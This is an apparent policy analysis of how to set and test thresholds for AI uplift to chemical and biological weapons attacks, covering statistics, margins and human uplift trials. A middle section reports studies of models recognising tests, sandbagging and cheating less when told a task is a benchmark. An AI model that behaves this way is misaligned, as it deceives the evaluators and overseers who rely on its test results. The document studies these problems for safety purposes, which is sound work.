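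The footnote's context explains some of this, because it accompanies advice on using AI in fields such as healthcare and lending, where regulators might forbid a particular use before the risk becomes critical. The paper's example is a model with a slight risk of leaking private data, which may be unsuitable for health or voter records but acceptable elsewhere. Restricting certain uses makes sense there, but less so for a model that can help people make weapons, because the danger comes from what users ask for and a rule about approved uses won't stop an attacker.

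The conflict extends beyond the footnote. The same general guidance recommends placing intolerable-risk thresholds at "approximately the 'substantial' level", which agrees with the case study. But it later calls intolerable risks absolute, with no benefit that could justify accepting them, and asks regulators to give guidance on weighing "potentially substantial risks" against potentially substantial benefits as models approach that point. This later passage agrees with the footnote.

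The choice between the readings would affect whether some models could be released. Suppose a model raises novices' success at one stage by 27 points and also speeds up vaccine research. If substantial help is only critical, a regulator could weigh the vaccine research against the danger and allow a release. If it is intolerable, the developer must reduce the risk before release, whatever the benefits.

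For CBRN weapons, the case study should take precedence over the footnote. It deals with these weapons directly, attaches numbers to the word and explains that the limit is meant to fall below the severe level. The footnote would be harmless if the report limited it to decisions about particular uses of a model. Until then, a company could quote the report to justify releasing the model with the 27-point rise.

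### The objection that 25 points is arbitrary

Raman and colleagues give general reasons for putting the limit above detectable help and below expert-level help, and they compare it with Anthropic's yellow line. But neither the reasons nor the comparison justifies choosing 25 points over 20 or 30. Raman and colleagues do argue for a specific number elsewhere in the report, where they propose treating a model as a risk for deceiving its evaluators if it can tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time. A model with no idea would be right about 50% of the time by guessing, so 60% indicates some real ability. That argument is rough, and they have low confidence in it, but it gives a reason for the number by comparing it with chance.

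One way to derive a number would be to start from a risk threshold, such as the cap that Koessler and colleagues describe on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a given harm. As an illustration, suppose a government will accept at most one additional successful attack every 100 years because of a model. The permitted rise in attackers' success then depends on how often people attempt attacks:

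| Attempts | Additional successes from a 25-point rise | Rise that would meet the government's limit |
|---|---|---|
| One every 25 years | One every 100 years | 25 points |
| One every 5 years | One every 20 years | 5 points |
| One every year | One every 4 years | 1 point |

These figures assume that the rise applies to the whole attack and that the model doesn't encourage more people to try. On those assumptions, 25 points is the right limit if somebody attempts an attack every 25 years, and 25 times too high if somebody attempts one every year. The Berkeley team doubts such estimates, which explains why its paper states neither the number of attempts nor the acceptable number of successes. Anyone who adopts 25 points is still making some judgement about both, whether or not they write it down.

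*Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that Anthropic tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable level of risk if it took no further precautions. It wanted to make its decisions easier for outsiders to check and to resist commercial pressure to relax its standards. Anthropic had already conceded there that this approach "may inevitably result in somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". The Berkeley paper adopted one of those thresholds without supplying the missing argument for it.

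They reply to the objection that thresholds need only be "good, not perfect" and should err on the side of safety. They had no better-established figure, and waiting for a proper derivation would have left them without a number.

The reply makes a persuasive case for choosing some number now. In the earlier example of five releases that each added 8 points, a limit of 25 points over search alone stopped the fourth release. A limit of 30 would have stopped the same one, and a limit of 20 would have stopped the third. A moderate error in the limit would therefore have changed the outcome by at most one release, whereas a developer with no fixed limit could have released all five.

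A stated number also gives critics a specific limit to dispute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) makes this case for dividing risks into tiers, arguing that defining "unacceptable" risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". A limit of 25 points does this only in part. Someone who thinks it too lax can propose 15, but neither side can tell from the number alone how many additional attacks it would allow, and they need to know that to decide how much risk to accept.

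"Good, not perfect" is less persuasive as a defence of a 25-point limit in particular. Erring on the side of safety favours a lower limit, though protecting developers who run sensitive tests is a reason to stay above about 10 points. In the worked example, where experts are 60 points ahead of novices, those two aims leave a wide range between the detectable and severe levels. A limit of 25 is towards the cautious end of that range, but so are 20 and 30. Where experts are only 20 points ahead, 25 is outside the range, and caution favours the half-gap limit instead.

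Other industries also use round numbers. Raman and colleagues mention a common standard for health products of 95% reliability with 95% confidence, which is as much a convention as 25 points. But manufacturers can count device failures and regulators can tighten the standard if patients come to harm, whereas nobody can responsibly correct a weapons threshold by waiting to see how many attacks succeed.

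Correcting the plan-quality limit would require trials that connect test results to practical ability. The limit would be too strict as a measure of immediate danger if novices whose plans improved by 25 points still failed nearly every practical exercise used as a safe stand-in for the real task, and too lax if novices with a 15-point improvement began to succeed. Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release*, a 2025 article by the Berkeley group, describes an intolerable-risk threshold as a measurable point at which "specific dangerous scenarios become possible". A 25-point rise is measurable, but the group has not shown that any dangerous scenario becomes possible there. Until someone does, crossing the limit is good evidence that a model needs stronger safeguards and harder tests, but weak evidence that the risk becomes intolerable at 25 points rather than 24.

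## Setting the limit below the severe level

In the worked example, where novices succeed 20% of the time and experts 80%, a 25-point limit leaves a 35-point margin of safety below expert-level help. Raman and colleagues want a margin because risk estimates are uncertain, tests may not bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards are unreliable. They recommend conservative limits that can change as testing and safeguards improve, but they don't calculate how wide the margin should be, which depends on how much a test result can understate the help an attacker eventually gets.

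### Sampling error

The uplift measured in a trial depends partly on who takes part, so a different group of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. Suppose a trial has 97 people in each group, and about 25% succeed with search alone and 40% with search and the model. The measured uplift is 15 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 6.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 2 to 28 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true uplift in about 95% of trials.

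Raman and colleagues mention that a developer can check such a result by whether the mean is below the limit or by whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. With a 25-point limit, this model passes on the mean of 15 but fails on the upper end of 28.

The choice between the mean and the upper end of the interval matters most for models near the limit. If a model's true uplift were exactly at the 25-point limit, the mean would fall below the limit in about half of all trials, and the upper end would do so in about one in 40. For weapons that could kill thousands, using the upper end is better.

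Failing the rule doesn't show that a model has crossed the limit. The interval in the example also includes an uplift of only 2 points, which would hardly matter. Raman and colleagues say that an overlap between the interval and the limit should prompt more work with a larger sample. With 165 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end would fall just below 25.

The interval rule therefore creates a margin that shrinks as the trial grows. The figures below use an assumed 25% success rate for novices with search alone.

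| People in each group | Largest measured rise that passes | Distance below the 25-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 7 points | 18 points |
| 97 | about 12 points | 13 points |
| 165 | about 15 points | 10 points |
| 400 | about 18 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | about 21 points | 4 points |

The interval rule makes it harder to pass with a small trial, whereas a ban on every statistically significant rise gives developers a reason to run small trials that find nothing. Trials large enough to pass the interval rule are also expensive. A developer whose model truly adds 15 points would need about 335 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing.

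### Tests that miss what a model can do

A larger trial reduces chance error, but it can't correct for a test that consistently understates a model's abilities. Evaluators call drawing out those abilities "elicitation". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that tests can measure when a model reaches a threshold only if elicitation is sufficient.

Even a well-funded developer can test its models incompletely. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (generating several answers and picking the best). Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

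A test that allows a model only one attempt at each question can miss most of what a patient user could obtain. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a user who makes five attempts and can recognise a correct answer will get at least one 67% of the time.

A model's measured ability also depends on how the questions are worded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, and found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could give near-chance results on others. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

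To reduce these errors, Raman and colleagues recommend giving expert testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and letting them fine-tune it and connect it to other software. Testers may still miss an ability if the fine-tuning data is too poor or too narrow to reveal it, or if an advanced model resists fine-tuning to conceal it.

Testers can estimate a minimum allowance for weak elicitation by running the same task twice, once with ordinary methods and once with more thorough ones. If the thorough methods add 8 points, a trial that used ordinary methods needs an allowance of at least 8. In the example above, that would move the interval from 2–28 points to 10–36. The allowance needs to be larger than 8 if even more thorough methods continue to add points.

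### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and perform differently as a result. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's warning that a model might sandbag a test of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice. Anthropic also thought its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed.

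Raman and colleagues doubt that current methods can detect such deception directly, so they propose measuring how well a model can tell tests from real use instead. They set a provisional limit of 60%. A developer whose model reaches this limit should stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend.

Raman and colleagues want developers to repeat the check often during training. A high score is a warning, but a low score is only weak evidence that the model can't recognise tests, because a model that already recognised them could answer these questions at random and keep scoring 50%.

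Recent models appear to be past 60%. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-model developer scored highest.

With equal numbers of test and real transcripts, an AUROC of 0.76 guarantees that some cutoff on the model's ratings would sort at least 65% of the transcripts correctly, though AUROC is not itself the percentage of correct answers. The lowest-scoring models would therefore exceed the Berkeley limit at their best cutoff. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, using the questions that worked best for each, and they regard the result as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests without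 being asked.

Like American models, some Chinese models can recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that Neo Research found could recognise tests.

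A model's recognition that it is being tested affects the margin only if it changes the results, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

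In *SayDo* (2026), a study of simulated robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning indicated that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Yet the study found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing stated awareness of a test changed open-weight models' answers only slightly, if at all. One explanation is that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence for this.

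The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in tests than in roughly comparable real use. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

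These experiments are mostly about conduct, such as cheating or ignoring a warning, so they can't show how much a model would hold back on a test of weapons knowledge. The direction of the error matters more on that kind of test, because a poor score makes the model look safer rather than more dangerous, as it would on a conduct test.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's behaviour in real use from its behaviour in tests and checks whether a safety claim still holds given the difference. If this method is applied to a 25-point limit on uplift, a measured rise of 15 points satisfies the limit only if the model held back less than 10 points in the test. If the model would have raised success by 27 points in real use, the test missed 12 points and the model is over the limit.

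They also prove that an average score can't reveal the difference, however many runs go into it. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Evaluators need to compare results under test-like and realistic conditions. Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research on models' internal states that found signs that models recognised a test in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

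Developers don't always publish what outsiders need for the calculation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Without the direction and size of the effect, nobody can calculate an allowance for it, and evaluators should withhold a verdict. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

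### Gains after the test

Even a perfect test measures a model only as it is on the day of the test. Users later find better prompts, fine-tune the model or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but notes that it is difficult to rule out that later scaffolding could make an AI system dangerous. The paper concludes that to argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, developers must show a large margin.

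Testers can reduce the allowance for later gains by trying foreseeable improvements themselves. The allowance then has to cover only improvements they didn't foresee, for as long as people can use the model. Suppose unforeseen improvements add 4 points a year. A closed model that its developer retests every six months needs an allowance of 2 points, because the developer can restrict or withdraw it if the next result is too high. An open-weight model that people use for five years needs an allowance of 20 points.

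Developers have a strong reason to leave a wider margin for open weights, since they can't recall the weights or monitor what people do with them. Raman and colleagues recommend the halfway limit particularly for models intended for open release. In the worked example, that limit is 30 points below expert level. They also expect cheaper computing and wider expertise to make fine-tuning easier, so a margin that is adequate at release may later become too small.

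The time society needs to respond also matters. Raman and colleagues suggest that a firm line may be appropriate earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyber attacks, because new physical defences against CBRN attacks often take longer and cost more than software patches.

### Testing before a model reaches the limit

Developers can also gain time by testing models before they are close to the limit. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tests at the critical level of difficulty and within some margin of it, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress. Evaluators who test a model only on expert-level tasks may see a series of failures followed by a sudden success.

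Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, expressed this kind of margin in training compute. A model's results were supposed to be low enough that a model trained with up to six times as much effective compute would still be below the threshold. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as the number of operations.

The buffer was hard to put into practice because it required predicting how abilities would grow with compute. When Anthropic reviewed the policy in October 2024, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It had relied on observations and rough forecasts instead. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly, but thought numerical predictions might be needed later.

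The policy that replaced it that month also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had completed its latest round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy again, basing it on published safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. These reports can describe more than a single compute ratio, but they don't by themselves guarantee a fixed distance below a threshold.

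### How quickly progress uses up a margin

A longer interval between tests requires a wider margin. In the earlier example, each new release added 8 points to novices' success. If releases came every two months, uplift would grow by 24 points between tests six months apart. A model that tested at 24 points, just below the limit, could have a successor at 48 before the next test. That would exceed the severe level where experts are 40 points ahead of novices, but not where they are 60 points ahead.

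Measuring the actual rate for uplift would require repeated trials with the same task and baseline. Some measurements exist for evaluation awareness. The 43% that cheema quotes for Mythos 5.2 compares with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all Anthropic models from the same year. In peralice's experiment, the effect of mentioning a benchmark grew from 4 points to 27 between consecutive versions of Fable. If a similar change occurred in a capability test, an allowance based on the older model would be 23 points too small for the newer one.

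A developer can also sense that its safety margin is shrinking without being able to say how much remains. In its June 2026 system card, a public account of its tests reproduced in *claude fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier weapons threshold for not being quantitative. Without a number for the threshold, outsiders can't calculate how close a model is to it.

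### Sizing the margin

The gap between novices' and experts' success rates limits how wide the margin can be. If novices succeed at a task 25% of the time and experts 45%, an increase of 20 points brings novices to the severe level, which is expert performance. A limit of 25 points is 5 points above that level, so it leaves no margin.

The interval rule doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 people in each group, a model with a measured rise of almost 21 points could still pass under a 25-point limit, even though it had brought novices to expert level. Evaluators first have to lower the limit. Setting it halfway to expert level, at a rise of 10 points, leaves a margin of 10 points.

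Such a low limit is difficult to test. With 97 people in each group, even a model with a measured uplift of zero would fail, because the upper end of the uplift estimate would be about 12 points. It would take about 145 people in each group for that model to pass.

Toxicologists have a method for choosing the size of a safety margin. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* mentions the acceptable daily intakes that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for chemicals in food. To set such a limit, toxicologists conventionally take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. One factor of 10 allows for differences between animals and people, and another for differences among people. Because each factor has a stated purpose, scientists can change one when they have better data without redoing the rest of the calculation.

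Evaluators could set an uplift limit in the same way, by subtracting separate allowances from the severe level. Suppose experts are 60 points ahead of novices, and evaluators allow 10 points for weak elicitation, 10 for evaluation awareness and 15 for later improvements. The limit would be 25 points, and the interval rule would deal with sampling error. These allowances are invented to illustrate how the Berkeley number might be justified. If experts were only 30 points ahead, the same allowances would exceed the gap, and no result could establish that the model was safe.

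The halfway rule avoids that outcome by making the margin proportional to the gap. But the errors don't necessarily shrink when the gap does. The rule is a reasonable default until evaluators have good estimates of the errors. Separate allowances should then replace it.

### The case against a wide margin

A wide margin has drawbacks even if no attack ever happens. The most obvious is the loss of useful science, since knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or study toxins. For example, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, complains that the precautions on Claude Fable 5 caused the system to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, for a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions.

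Crossing a limit need not make a model unavailable for research. The biologists in this case could still get answers from the older model. Raman and colleagues say that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove many of the restrictions. A wide margin might prevent the release of such a model altogether, so the developer would need good evidence for each allowance.

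False alarms are another drawback. If ten models each truly add 15 points and developers test them with 97 people per group, about seven will fail the interval rule despite being below the limit. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem with compute thresholds, which can overwhelm evaluators with large but harmless models. Testing these models leaves evaluators less time for dangerous ones.

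Larger trials produce fewer false alarms. With about 335 people in each group, eight of the ten models would pass. A developer could also start with a small trial and pay for a larger one only if the interval overlaps the limit, provided that it sets the rules in advance and counts all the results. Otherwise it could keep running trials until the model passed by chance. The remaining false alarms would waste time and money, but wrongly clearing a model could contribute to many deaths.

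The most serious objection is that people will ignore a limit that models exceed too early. The 60% limit on test recognition may already be an example. The models that Li and colleagues tested appear to exceed it, and developers have since released more capable ones. If every frontier model exceeds a limit, the limit no longer helps anyone decide which models need urgent attention.

Setting two lines would deal with much of this problem. Crossing the early line could require harder tests and preparation, as Anthropic's yellow line did. Crossing the later line, still below the severe level, could require the developer to stop. Developers could realistically accept the consequence of crossing the early line, and the later line would be less likely to produce false alarms.

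Developers also need to be able to correct a threshold that is too strict, but this makes it easier for them to move one that is merely inconvenient. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. The next month it published its uncertain judgement that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. The timing doesn't show that the revision favoured the model. But a developer that changes a threshold shortly before a close decision should publish the model's result under both versions, so that outsiders can see whether the change affected the outcome.

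## Testing a model against the levels

The three levels describe what people achieve with a model's help, so the most direct test is an experiment on people. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it without the model. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers more often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that the model answers alone.

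### How an uplift trial works

The organisers of a trial first decide whose abilities they want to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a laboratory, which was open only to adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Other trials recruit people with doctorates to find out how much a model helps somebody who already has training.

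The organisers then assign people to the groups at random, so that neither group ends up with more talented or determined people. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician put 77 people in the group with models and 76 in the control group.

Both groups need the same resources apart from the model. Hong and colleagues let everyone use search engines, textbooks and videos, but not messaging. They blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group, so a difference in training couldn't explain a difference in results.

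Scorers shouldn't know which group produced the work they are scoring. Hong and colleagues had two couriers who took no part in the scoring collect laboratory samples and mix the groups' samples together. However, participants know which group they are in, because a chatbot has no placebo, and those who expect the model to help may try harder.

Finally, the organisers compare the groups according to a plan they filed in advance. Without one, they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. If a useless model is tested at five independent stages, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 23% chance that at least one stage will show an apparent effect. The plan also has to cover people who leave. In the laboratory trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. Ignoring them could make a model look more helpful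 than it is if the people it helped least were the most likely to quit.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. When each participant either succeeds or fails, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% standard of significance. With a 25% success rate in the control group, the formula gives these sizes:

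| True rise in success | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,250 |
| 10 points | about 325 |
| 15 points | about 150 |
| 25 points | about 55 |
| 40 points | about 20 |

A trial with ten people in each group would detect a true rise of 25 points only about 22% of the time. Most such trials would find no significant effect from a model that had reached the Berkeley limit.

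Telling the levels apart is harder than detecting that a model helps at all. If a trial with 55 people in each group measures a rise of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 42. The model has almost certainly helped, but its help could be anywhere from detectable to far beyond substantial.

Trials that grade work on a scale can be much smaller than pass-or-fail trials, because a score carries more information. If the standard deviation of scores (how widely they spread around the average) is 13 points within each group, a trial needs about six people per group to detect a 25-point rise and about 27 to detect a 10-point rise. But six people can't represent the range of skill and persistence among possible attackers.

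### Trials of written plans

In most of the early trials, participants produced written work. Hong and colleagues include two 2024 studies in this group, one by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a research organisation, and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Neither tested whether people could do in a laboratory what they had written.

Few developers publish trials of any kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list isn't a full history, since it omits an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3 that Ho and Berg mention.

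Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the company's own trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Rise over control | Ratio to control |
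|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Opus 4 gave substantial help under the Berkeley test for plan quality, and Sonnet 4 did not. Anthropic instead used ratios, judging that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below both figures. The same result is therefore intolerable under the Berkeley test and acceptable under Anthropic's, although Anthropic treated it as too close to the thresholds to rule out the need for stronger protections.

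The two tests disagree because the rise that a ratio allows depends on the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, so Anthropic's acceptable range allowed a rise of 45 points. The ratio is the stricter limit when the control group scores below about 14%, and the 25-point test is stricter above that.

Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic's upper limit, five times 25%, is 125%, which no group could reach if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scale's range. Its alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a rise of 80 points, because that would take the group from 25% to 105%.

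The result is also somewhat uncertain statistically. Anthropic gave the scores for the control and Opus 4 groups as plus or minus 13 points, but did not explain with the scores what that range measured. If 13 points is the standard deviation in groups of nine, the true rise is probably between about 25 and 51 points. If it is already a 95% margin for each average, the rise could be from about 20 to 56 points, and a rise at the lower end would not count as substantial.

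Every participant in the trial also had at least one critical failure, so a plan could earn a good average score and still not work.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has also tested whether its models help experts. Its *System Card* (November 2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task. Those who used Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the control group's score. Anthropic had announced beforehand that more than twice the control score would be an important signal.

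The control group must have scored about 0.34, so the model fell short of that line by roughly one point out of 100. But scores rose by about 33 points, well over the Berkeley limit. In an earlier round, by the same calculation, Opus 4 raised experts' scores by about 22 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 by about 10. The rounds aren't strictly comparable, because the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had two.

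Anthropic also counted critical failures, of which a protocol could have up to 18. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model, so an average below 4.5 would have been another signal. Experts with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the limit to 1.8, which a model would have to be more dangerous to reach. Experts with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both limits.

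Anthropic argued that the lower figure better represented the obstacles people would meet when carrying out a protocol. A rough calculation supports this. If all 18 failures are equally likely and independent, a protocol has none of them about 0.6% of the time when the average is 4.5, and about 15% of the time when the average is 1.8. A model could therefore have reached the old limit while almost every protocol was still useless.

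The change may have mattered for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of that model, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial. If that figure is right, the model crossed the limit Anthropic used in 2025 but not the one it adopted in February 2026.

Anthropic ran another trial for Opus 4.6 with 20 molecular biologists, who had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. But Anthropic had decided beforehand to look for both a significant difference and some complete successes, and the graders didn't broadly regard any plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. There was no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

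These trials provide little evidence about novices. An expert may be able to use a good protocol that a novice can't, so a 33-point rise for experts could matter more than a 38-point rise for novices. The Berkeley tests count both rises the same way.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with models and working without them. Another 47 had technical backgrounds, and each typically did a single programming task, either with models or without them. The study used several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

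Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio overstates how many times higher the success rate is. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so it was about 3.4 times as high. That rise of 12 percentage points is close to the Berkeley example of merely detectable help.

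Effects on individual tests were much larger. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices' scores rose from 10% to 41% with models, while experts without models scored 31%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to troubleshoot laboratory problems, novices' scores rose from 5% to 28%, while experts scored 22%. Both results meet the definition of severe help, because the models brought novices to expert level or beyond.

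The virology test is a real example of the narrow gap discussed earlier. Experts scored only 17 points higher than unaided novices, so a flat 25-point rule would miss the result.

The comparison with experts favours the novices because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave novices ample time. On the one task where all participants received the key scientific paper, those with models scored slightly lower than those without (53% against 58%), so some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. But the organisers mistakenly left out part of the instructions for the task with the paper, which may also have affected the scores.

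### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They had goals but no instructions, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks.

Only four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The organisers had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

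The trial is still informative about the Berkeley limit. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher. The trial can't exclude a doubling of a very low success rate, but it makes a 25-point rise in completing this workflow within eight weeks very unlikely.

The Berkeley limit applies to each stage, though, and cell culture looks different from the others. In this stage, which means keeping living cells growing, 69% of people succeeded with models and 55% without. The difference of 13.5 points narrowly missed statistical significance, and the interval runs from about −2 to 28, so it includes both no help and substantial help. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, that analysis is less reliable because the model could have affected who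 stayed.

Because the results were sparse, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1.42 would raise a 6.6% success rate by less than 3 percentage points, but a 55% rate by about 23.

Finer measurements showed more benefit from the models. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A trial that recorded only final success would have missed this progress, which could matter to an attacker who had more than eight weeks.

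### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

The results cover almost the whole range of the Berkeley levels:

| Task | Without model | With model | Rise | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' answers, pathogen test | 10% | 41% | 31 points | Severe |
| Novices' answers, virology test | 5% | 28% | 23 points | Severe |
| Acquisition plans, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 points | Substantial |
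| Experts' protocols, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 34% | 67% | about 33 points | Substantial |
| Acquisition plans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 17 points | Below substantial |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | 55% | 69% | 13.5 points | Uncertain |
| Central laboratory workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | No help found |

Opus 4 was available in the acquisition trial, the test of novices answering questions and the laboratory study, so better models don't explain the difference in results. The tasks, participants and baselines differed, so subtracting one result from another isn't meaningful. But the pattern suggests that help with written tasks only partly carries over to practical work.

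One reason is that graders give partial credit to a plan even when it contains a mistake serious enough to make it fail in practice. Anthropic warned about this in its trial with Opus 4.5, saying it expected even one critical failure to make a protocol unworkable.

Another is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Novices in the laboratory trial, including those who could use models, rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Watching someone perform a technique may teach it better than reading a description.

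But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Cell culture is supposed to depend on it heavily, yet more than half of the control group succeeded. On a task that required correct written designs for pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong answers, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

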